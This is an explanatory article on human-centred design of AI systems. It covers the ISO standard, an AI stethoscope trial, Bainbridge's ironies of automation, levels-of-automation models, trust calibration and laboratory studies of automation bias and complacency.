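# Human-centred design of AI systems and the argument that AI needs it

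## What human-centred design is and what is claimed for it in AI

Human-centred design is a way of building systems that starts with a study of the people who will use them, their work and their workplace, and that tests the design with them repeatedly. Its advocates argue that AI needs it even more than earlier software did. They have in mind cases like the AI stethoscope that Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) tried in UK general practices in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*. Stethoscopes of this kind had scored well in earlier accuracy tests, but after twelve months 70% of the practices that received it had stopped using it or seldom used it, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*. Mihir Kelshiker, who co-led the study, attributed the decline to extra steps in routine care and a poor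 connection to electronic health records.

### The standard and its cycle

The reference definition of human-centred design comes from an international standard, Part 210 of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019). It describes an approach to development that tries to make interactive systems more usable by concentrating on their use and by applying human factors. Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the science of how people perform with machines and procedures. A system is usable to the extent that specified users can reach specified goals in a specified context with effectiveness (how accurately and completely they reach them), efficiency (how much time, effort and money they use) and satisfaction. Usability therefore depends on the users, their goals and the context. For example, a stethoscope that suits a research nurse with half an hour per patient may be hopeless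 for a doctor with ten minutes.

ISO counts training, documentation, support and people as parts of an interactive system, so an AI model is only one part of what is being designed. ISO chose the term "human-centred" over "user-centred" to include people who are affected by a system but never use it, such as a patient referred for a heart scan because of the stethoscope's result.

The 2019 edition is still the current one, since ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2025. A companion from June 2026, Part 222 of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2026), gives organisations a way to assess their own human-centred design. The procedure itself has hardly changed since an earlier standard, ISO 13407. It has four activities:

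1. Understand and specify the context of use. The team finds out who the users are, what they are trying to do, with what resources and in what surroundings, and writes down how the work goes at present. For a stethoscope that would include the length of a consultation and the record system on the doctor's screen.
2. Specify the user requirements. The team turns those needs into statements that it can check a design against, and settles conflicts between them. One might be that a result reaches the patient's record without anyone retyping it.
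3. Produce design solutions. These begin as scenarios and rough sketches and become working prototypes.
4. Evaluate the designs against the requirements. Users try the prototype on realistic tasks, specialists inspect it, and somebody keeps watching after release.

The team then returns to whichever earlier step the evaluation shows it got wrong. ISO's reason for repeating steps is that nobody can specify every detail of an interaction in advance, and users often cannot say what they need until they have a possible solution to react to. This reason probably applies even more strongly to AI, because developers do not know how well a model will perform, or where it will fail, until they have trained it.

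Evaluation in this sense differs from a test score. ISO separates verification, evidence that a product meets its specification, from validation, evidence that it does its intended job in its intended surroundings. A model's accuracy on a set of recordings belongs to verification and is measured without doctors or patients, outside the waiting room.

### Where the idea came from

According to Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, engineers mostly built the machine first and then trained operators to cope with it until the Second World War, after which they began to fit machines to people. Computing went through a similar change in the 1980s, when non-experts began using machines built for experts. In 1985 John Gould and Clayton Lewis set out three principles for designers: focus early on users and their tasks, measure how people perform with the system, and redesign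 it repeatedly based on the results. The ISO cycle closely resembles these principles written as a procedure.

Their main example was a voicemail system at IBM. During testing, a user suggested a box for messages that still needed action, and IBM added it. Cockton (2008), in *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles*, considers this weak evidence. The principles emerged during the voicemail project, so it cannot show what happens when a team follows them from the start, and Cockton credits its success mostly to ordinary good design practice. He adds that a designer with some knowledge of human memory would have thought of the message box without any user's help. He also doubts that teams can realistically consider users "early", because a well-developed technology nearly always exists before anyone thinks about its users. His claim is about new technologies in general, but it seems to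 fit much of AI development, where a capable model exists first and people then look for uses for it.

Xu argues that the approach should extend to AI because AI, unlike older software, produces probabilistic outputs, can change its behaviour as it learns, and can start actions on its own. Advocates disagree about the role AI should have. Xu allows that an AI system may act as a collaborator so long as a human keeps final authority, whereas Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, insists that computers are not teammates and should support human activity.

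### Relying on a machine and trusting it

Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person did or could do, including sensing, judging and deciding as well as acting. The stethoscope automates one judgement and leaves the rest of the consultation to the doctor. An AI agent automates a longer stretch of work. It takes several steps towards a user's goal, acting on files, accounts or other systems, and the user may look only at the end result.

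People over-rely on automation when they accept output that is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject output that is right. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Researchers now apply the same terms to newer systems. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* treats reliance on AI agents as a central human factors problem in settings where time is short and information comes from many sources.

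Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting the right proportion of answers overall is not enough. Suppose a tool is right 80 times in 100 and its user, knowing this, accepts 80 of its answers at random. On average, the user will accept 64 right answers and reject 4 wrong ones, making 68 appropriate decisions. Accepting every answer would have produced 80. This user has no sense of when the tool is likely to be wrong, and providing that sense is a large part of what designers of AI tools hope to do.

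Whether someone is over-relying on an output also depends on what they use it for. Digital Health reported that about two-thirds of the people the stethoscope flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it, so its positive predictive value (the share of alerts that prove correct) was about one in three. A doctor who orders a blood test because of a flag is not over-relying on it, but one who starts treatment on the same evidence would be.

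Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour that trust influences but does not determine. For example, someone may trust a tool but not use it because they have no time to switch it on.

Trustworthiness concerns whether a system deserves trust, and a designer can raise trust without making the system more trustworthy. Lee and See report that a formal photograph of the author made readers trust a research article more, and that cool colours and a balanced layout did the same for a computer interface. They advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and think that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice if people can tell when to believe it. Shneiderman likewise warns that some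 trusted systems may not be trustworthy. So if users report more confidence after a redesign, that is not evidence that the system improved, and the added confidence may be harmful if the system is often wrong.

### Three claims

The argument that AI needs human-centred design usually arrives in one piece. It contains at least three claims, and each could be true without the others:

1. AI tools often fail in use because their developers neglected the users and their work.
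2. People cannot reliably supervise automation that its makers did not design for supervision.
3. Human-centred design makes AI more trustworthy.

The claim that systems fail because their users' needs are neglected is older than modern AI. ISO calls a poor understanding of user needs one of the major sources of system failure, but gives no figures. The claim would be weaker if most failed projects failed for other reasons, such as inaccurate models, bad data or cost, or if tools built without any study of users succeeded about as often as the rest. It also risks being circular, because once a tool has failed, someone can nearly always name a user need it did not meet. Even the stethoscope is not a clear example. Clinicians complained about workflow, but a device that raises two false alarms for every true one might lose its users however well it fitted the consultation.

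Shneiderman bases the claim about supervision on decades of criticism of automation. People have to put more effort into monitoring an autonomous machine because they are unsure what it will do, and performance is often worse as a result. Xu expects the same problems with AI, including weaker situation awareness (a person's grasp of what a system is doing now and will do next) and the decay of manual skills. Evidence that ordinary users catch most of a machine's serious errors without special design support would count against the claim. So would evidence that people miss these errors at the same rate whatever designers do, because supervision itself would then be the weak point and designing for it better would give false reassurance.

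The claim about trustworthiness matters most in practice and is the hardest to test. Shneiderman, whose framework aims for high human control and high automation together, says only that its methods are "more likely" to give reliable, safe and trustworthy designs. Even that modest claim would be weakened if fair comparisons showed that systems built with these methods let through as many errors, or did as much harm, as systems built without them. It would also be weakened if a redesign raised users' trust without improving their decisions. Such comparisons are rare, partly because a team with the time and money to study its users probably has more of other resources too. Cockton's complaint about the voicemail system fully applies here: describing a success afterwards in the language of the method does not show that the method produced it. The ISO standard does not settle the question either,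 because ISO states that the standard does not cover health or safety in detail.

Neglect could easily be a common cause of failure even if human-centred design does little to fix it. If people supervise machines poorly under any design, that counts against the versions of human-centred AI that rely on a human to catch the machine's mistakes.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why supervision might fail and where to look for failures, but not how often they happen or how large the effect is. Laboratory experiments can establish cause, because the experimenter decides when the machine errs and who gets which display, but volunteers on a short artificial task may not behave like professionals who have used a tool for months. Field studies, such as a well-known one of an eye-screening system in Thai clinics, reveal obstacles that nobody thought to put in an experiment,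 though usually at a few sites and with no comparison group. Accident investigations can reconstruct a single failure in great detail, but they leave out the occasions when the same arrangement worked, and incident databases have the same gap on a larger scale. Surveys and interviews record what people believe went wrong, which is useful evidence for the claim about neglect, though hindsight and the wish to excuse oneself can distort the answers. Researchers can directly test whether human-centred design improves anything only by giving some users the redesigned system and comparing them with users who don't have it.

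The stethoscope trial contains evidence of very different strength. The researchers randomised practices, so the stronger evidence comes from comparing all the practices that received the device with all those that did not, whether or not anyone used it. Medicine Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reported that, in this comparison, the device did not significantly increase detection of heart failure, atrial fibrillation or valve disease. A second analysis looked only at patients whom doctors had examined with the device, and found heart failure detected at 2.33 times the rate in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.26). StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, pointed out that this comparison group was curated and that the researchers could link records for only about half of the examined patients. Doctors may also have used the device when they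 already suspected heart trouble, which would raise the ratio regardless of what the algorithm contributed.

Patrik Bächtiger, the study's other lead author, concluded in Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that such tools can help, but only if doctors use them and they fit into the working day. He may well be right, but the evidence that the tools can help comes from the weaker comparison. A direct test of the design explanation would have to randomise practices between the original stethoscope and a version that its makers had fitted to the consultation and the record system.

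## Theory: why automating a task can make the remaining human work harder

The claim that people cannot reliably supervise automation unless its makers designed it for supervision comes largely from a five-page paper, *Ironies of Automation*. In it, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can enlarge the very problems with its human operator that the designer hoped to eliminate. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where operators in control rooms keep quantities such as temperature and pressure within limits, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the opposite of what one would expect.

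### The ironies

The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient, and so automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to make up a sensible job, so the designer may not have thought much about what support the operator will need. Designers also make mistakes, which Bainbridge thought could be a major source of trouble in running a plant, though she admitted that people who had figures on this were reluctant to publish them.

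The tasks left to the human are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skill with the controls. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, whereas beginners overshoot and the output swings around the target. But physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may control it like a beginner. Such an operator has to make an adjustment, wait for the result and then correct it, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from the last adjustment. When a person has to step in, something unusual has probably happened, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but has neither.

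Taking over requires knowledge as well. Operators need to understand how the plant behaves to work out what to try in a situation nobody foresaw. They build this understanding by acting and seeing the results, and the less they use it, the harder it is to recall. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant's state, which is very close to what researchers now call situation awareness. In manual plants, they might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to form this picture, which consisted more of predictions and decisions they expected to need than of raw readings. Someone who has to take over within seconds has no time to form it.

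Having the operator only watch, and call a supervisor when something looks wrong, doesn't help much if the supervisor is out of practice too. People are also bad at watching. Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, and somebody has to notice when it fails. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because an operator can copy down a number without taking it in.

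The step in Bainbridge's argument that matters most for AI is her claim that the person monitoring the machine has an impossible task. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than an operator, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, human judgement is a poor guide to which of them to accept.

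She also thought the job was miserable, because it was boring but carried responsibility. At one plant she knew of, operators working at night would turn off the automatic control and run the process by hand unless a manager was there.

The claims about attention and practice are empirical, and better experiments could overturn them. The point about checking a superior machine is closer to logic, but it has a gap, because a person may recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one in the time available. The steps are also fairly independent, so an operator who practises every week may still miss a rare fault.

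### Her remedies

Bainbridge proposed remedies for most of these problems and usually noted their drawbacks. Where an operator must notice a rare event quickly, there should be alarms, and if necessary alarms on the alarms, but many flashing red lights confuse people. Displays can show what a reading should be, but nobody will watch them if the computer rarely fails. Automation should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until nobody can correct it. If a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient.

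Whether and how a person should take over during a failure depends on how fast the failure develops and how much a shutdown costs. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. An aircraft cannot do that in flight, so its crew needs to practise responses until they are automatic, which gives them time to think. When a failure lasts only a few seconds, only a reliable automatic system can respond in time. Bainbridge wrote that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

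She did not oppose automation, and cited research in which it helped at high workloads. An autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator, for example, though people controlling a single variable did better by hand. In another study she cited, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

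She suggested that operators maintain their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practising in a simulator if that was not possible. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Unlike operators who deal with alarms all day, those whose system almost never needs help don't get this practice in their normal work, so the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Managers who bought the system to save on skilled labour are unlikely to welcome this. Strauch (2017), in a review also titled *Ironies of Automation*, gives the example of an airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The airline required pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual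 flying.

### Dividing the work between person and machine

If operators suffer because they get whatever tasks are left over, an obvious response is to divide the work deliberately. The best-known attempt dates from 1951, when a group of American psychologists under Paul Fitts, planning research for future air traffic control, drew up eleven statements about what people and machines each did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the list in full. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction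 and calculation, and doing many things at once. A designer who followed the list literally would automate what machines do better and leave the rest to people.

Machines are now better at some of the tasks the list assigned to people. Few organisations, for example, would now choose a person over a computer to store large amounts of information. Fitts's group expected something like this and wrote that they could not foresee what machines would be able to do. A more serious objection is that the list implies a designer can move a task from person to machine without changing anything else. Critics call this the substitution myth. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, for instance, argue that using a computer's strengths creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unanticipated ones. The same thing happens in the ironies, where the machine takes over the easy parts of a job and the hard parts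 get harder.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of why people automate tasks, which is mostly because machines perform them better. They do not think it was meant as a method for designing a particular system. That seems fair, but it gives designers little help. De Winter and Dodou also point out that the 1951 report identified several of the ironies decades early. It urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down, and suggested that engineers consider having machines monitor the people.

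Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, replaced the choice between person and machine with degrees of control. They were studying underwater vehicles that an operator controls from a distance and that can do part of the work themselves. Their scale has ten levels, usually given in roughly this form:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
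3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts and then tells the person.
8. It acts and tells the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Supervision changes most between levels 5 and 6. A level 5 system waits for the person's approval, but a level 6 system acts unless the person objects, so it will go ahead even if they aren't paying attention. An AI agent that asks before deleting a file is working at level 5. If it deletes the file and mentions this in a summary, it is working at level 7.

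Shneiderman objects that a single scale implies that more automation must always mean less human control. Such a scale also covers little of the work that comes before a decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage. The degree of automation depends on both how many stages the machine covers and how independently it acts in each. Laboratory researchers have since measured how increasing it affects people.

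In the first stage, for example, the AI stethoscope records the heart, but the doctor still has to place it properly and notice things it cannot record, such as swollen ankles. A poor recording spoils every later stage, so a more automated version might check the sound quality and reject noisy recordings.

In the second stage, an algorithm analyses the recording and flags suspected heart failure. The doctor now has to combine the flag with the patient's age, history and symptoms. The argument about unused skills would apply if the doctor stopped listening for heart murmurs because the algorithm does it, since the doctor would then get less practice at hearing them.

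At present, the doctor decides what to do about a flag. A new version could list the possible tests (level 2 on the scale) or recommend a particular one (level 4). If it recommends one, the doctor's job changes from forming a plan to finding a reason to disagree with one.

The last step is ordering the test. The software could order it once the doctor approves, the next morning unless the doctor cancels, or immediately with a note in the record. Because so many flags are false, a health service might let software order blood tests immediately but not start patients on a drug by the same rule, even though the stage and level of automation would be the same.

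The model gives designers a good set of questions, and the answers depend on the consequences of an error. But Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what happens in real ones. For example, a doctor surprised by a flag may take another recording before deciding.

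### Relying on a machine too much or too little

Even a good division of work between person and machine leaves the person to decide how much to rely on the machine. *Humans and automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, and disuse is under-reliance. Misuse includes automation complacency, which is checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, usually after it has worked well for a while. It also includes automation bias, which is following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

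Unlike misuse and disuse, abuse is committed by designers and managers. They automate functions without due regard for the effect on people, and the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine. The designer who leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks is doing this. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so some apparent user error may result from decisions made before anyone used the system.

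They trace disuse largely to false alarms, and false alarms to designers who set a detector's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose a tool catches 90% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it raises 180 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alerts are correct (its positive predictive value). In a general practice where only 10 in 1,000 have it, the same tool raises 9 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so only about 8% are correct. A doctor there who starts ignoring the alerts is reacting reasonably to experience, but will probably miss some of the nine patients who were correctly flagged.

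Lee and See say trust should match what the machine can do, and they divide this match into three parts. Calibration is how well the level of trust fits the machine's capability. Resolution is whether a large difference in capability produces a similarly large difference in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment or to the machine as a whole. If a tool is right 80% of the time, a user who accepts 80 of its 100 answers at random has well-calibrated trust with no specificity.

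People can base their trust on a machine's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers made it). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile, so Lee and See recommend interfaces and training that convey all three. In their view, trusting people are not necessarily careless. In one experiment they review, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of a machine's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. The result surprised researchers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

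### How much of this applies to AI

Strauch, a former investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, finds many accidents that fit the theory on ships and aircraft, the kind of settings it was built on. In one, the captain and staff captain of the cruise ship Crown Princess gave the automated navigation system unsuitable settings and then left the bridge. The second mate could not understand why the ship was turning so much, so he switched the system off and steered by hand. His steering made the swings larger, until the ship leaned 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. This closely resembles the oscillation predicted in 1983. However, it supports the point about situation awareness better than the one about decaying skills, because the mate did not know about the settings and Strauch offers no evidence that the mate had once steered better. Accidents chosen because they fit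 a theory also cannot show how often operators took over successfully.

Meanwhile these industries have become safer. In 1983 two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When Strauch wrote, the latest fatal crash of a commercial jet there was in 2013. He attributes the improvement partly to better training and oversight, and partly to more automation, such as systems that warn pilots of high ground ahead. This doesn't contradict the ironies, which concern how hard the human's work is once something has gone wrong. Automation can make problems harder for the human to handle while making them much less common. But the improvement does mean that the ironies aren't a general case against automation.

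Several steps of the argument change when it is applied to AI. Losing delicate manual control matters little to someone who uses AI to write letters. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research on pilots which found that automation left manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to stay aware of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If that is generally true, the original paper overemphasised manual skills, and its point about thinking applies to office work as well as to control rooms.

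Not every skill suffers when a machine takes over part of it. Two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Margondai and colleagues think it is an open question whether generative AI will be different. It might be, because earlier tools stored information and did calculations, while generative AI composes the answer. They also suggest that people who delegate may keep the ability to decide what they want but lose the ability to verify what they get.

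The 1983 argument also assumes that the operator was once good at the job. Strauch warns that much of what researchers assume about people and automation comes from highly trained operators of complex systems, and that automation is now reaching people with little training. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that novices who delegate a task may never acquire the skills they need to oversee it. This is a worse problem than skill decay, because half an hour of manual practice per shift can refresh an existing skill but is a slow way to learn a new one.

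Bainbridge's point about time pressure applies only partly to AI. She thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not working against the clock, and a lawyer reviewing a contract drafted by AI can stop for an hour without doing any harm. Time pressure is a problem again with AI agents. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), as agents become more autonomous, they pursue a goal without the user's input at each step, so the user has fewer chances to intervene before an action takes effect.

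The half-hour figure for the limit on attention probably should not be applied to people supervising AI agents, because it comes from displays on which almost nothing happens. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that produce reasoning, plans and tool use faster than anyone can review them, and that request permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. This overload may need a different remedy from boredom. If agents improve until their serious errors are rare, supervisors could be overloaded and also struggle to stay alert for those errors, as people did with the quiet displays.

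Mitchell and colleagues, who want developers to build deliberate pauses into agents' work, also state the irony more strongly than Bainbridge did. They claim that the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness degrade. Bainbridge wrote only that the operator's contribution "may" become more crucial as control systems advance, and she allowed that practice and good design could prevent the decline. Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper, and its stronger claim is a hypothesis about AI agents that needs its own evidence.

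Whether a person can check a more capable machine depends on the task. People can often test the result without repeating the machine's work, for example by looking up a citation or running the code. But an easy check can lead people to look no further. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, and that an agent will do what its plan says. Long open-ended text may have no single right answer to compare it with and no specified rules to check it against, which leaves the reader worse off than the operator of 1983.

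The advice that automation should fail obviously is the hardest to apply to AI, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Users sometimes take good style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Omissions are even harder to notice. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that, when given a particular task, leave out safety-critical signals they could otherwise report. If a doctor asks such a model about one thing on a scan, it might not mention another. The paper predicts, based on older research on automation bias, that the doctor will not find the omitted problem independently. This is plausible, but it is inferred from older machines, not observed in doctors using these models.

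Errors that are irregular as well as fluent also complicate the account of trust. A plant operator can learn that a controller performs poorly during start-up and watch it closely then. Margondai and colleagues describe AI systems that outperform experts on some well-defined tasks but fail at others, and cite a 2024 study in which language models' stated confidence was high whether or not they were right. If users can find no pattern in the failures, they will learn from experience roughly how often the tool is wrong but not when, so their trust may become well calibrated but remain unspecific. More practice with the tool would not fix this unless it included some independent way of finding out which answers were wrong.

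AI adds a difficulty that the control rooms did not have, because companies commonly train language models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues point to a possible loop in which poor oversight feeds back into training. When a tired user approves a bad action, the error gets through, and the approval could also help train the next version of the agent.

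## Laboratory experiments on people supervising automation

Bainbridge's claim that people are bad at monitoring came from experiments with displays on which almost nothing happened. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used a task closer to a pilot's. Their 40 subjects used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some subjects, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, subjects whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its misses than subjects whose routine varied in reliability.

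The comparison was between steady and changing reliability, and some of the steady routines were consistently poor, so the result does not prove that good machines make people careless. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the misses very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. They could therefore monitor well enough, at least for half an hour, but stopped doing so when they had other work. That may have been sensible, since steering goes wrong at once if nobody attends to it. Whether it counts as complacency depends on how much checking the routine needed, which a difference between two groups cannot show.

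### Missed events and wrong advice

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

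Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. The students with the aid also followed about 65% of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked, they averaged 83.03 correct responses, about eleven more than the 71.85 of the students without it. On the twelve events where it failed, they averaged about six fewer. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails and how serious each mistake is. If mistakes on those twelve events had been twice as serious as mistakes on the other 88, the aid would have done slightly more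 harm than good.

The students, on average, underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events and 94% of its instructions were right, but their average estimate for both figures was about 81 or 82%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, although gauges they knew to be accurate contradicted them. This suggests that telling users how often a tool is wrong may not cure over-reliance, because these users already thought the aid was worse than it was. Skitka reports that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more mistakes of both kinds. That is only a correlation among 39 people, and those who made many mistakes may have explained them to themselves this way afterwards.

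Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students working alone with two-person crews, in which the second student shared the monitoring but also had multiplication problems to do. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed. A plausible reason is that trained people can check an instruction when it appears, but have no cue to check when the automation fails to announce an event.

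Students earning course credit have little to lose, so it matters whether professionals behave the same way. Aviation Today described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

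### Looking without seeing

Someone who follows wrong advice may not have checked it, or may have checked it and believed it anyway. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded every mouse click to find out which. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves leaked or stuck and sensors failed. Fourteen students diagnosed and managed the faults by hand, and three other groups of 14 each used a different aid. One aid gave a diagnosis, another added a list of actions to take, and the most automated one carried out the actions once the student approved. The researchers warned the students to check each diagnosis, which usually meant opening two to four readings on the screen.

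Students with an aid worked faster and diagnosed almost all the faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those working by hand. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 working by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas students who caught the error slowed down sharply. This suggested that they had looked at the readings without taking them in. Manzey and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 88 students and only the most automated aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided about a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis,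 five of them after opening all the necessary readings. Four of those five could not report the readings correctly, and three of the four remembered the normal nitrogen flow that the diagnosis implied, when the actual flow had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

The numbers are tiny, but the finding suggests a problem for human oversight. An organisation that records which documents a reviewer opened before approving a decision would have judged these students diligent. Bainbridge raised the same objection to written logs.

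The second experiment also tested the effect of experience. Of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail once, 2 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The first group's trust had mostly recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on checking almost everything. A longer run of correct diagnoses beforehand made no clear difference. Six students accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five did so after twenty. This is hard to reconcile with the usual view that complacency builds up while a machine works well, though a session of a couple of hours is a poor test of that view.

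How often people accepted wrong advice varied too much between experiments for any single figure to be representative. With the most automated aid, 36% of students accepted the first wrong diagnosis in one experiment and about 20% in the other. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with much the same task in which the figures were 21% and 75%.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

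The three aids in the first of these experiments differed in how much they did, but students accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often with each. Many researchers had expected more automation to be worse. They call the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* as one in which a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but worsens performance when it fails.

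Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea in 2014 with a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 18 earlier experiments. Each had compared at least two degrees of automation. Because the experiments measured such different things, the researchers converted the results to ranks. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, then again by how well people performed, treating two versions as tied on performance unless the difference was statistically significant.

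Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It compares the versions two at a time and asks whether the more automated one also had the higher score. If it always did, tau is +1; if it never did, tau is −1; and if there is no pattern, tau is around 0. Leaving ties aside, a tau of +.5 means that about three comparisons in four went in the expected direction and one went the other way. The averages were:

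| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts (a negative figure for workload means less of it), but only the benefit while the automation works is secure. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. A one-tailed test counts only results in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. That is defensible here because the researchers made their prediction beforehand. With a two-tailed test, which counts results in either direction, the p-value rises to about .06 for performance after a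 breakdown and about .10 for situation awareness, both above the usual threshold of .05. The p-value for workload also seems to be wrong, because the test statistic printed with it corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11. Results also varied between experiments. Of the nine that measured performance after a breakdown, five found it worse with more automation, three found essentially no relationship and one found it better.

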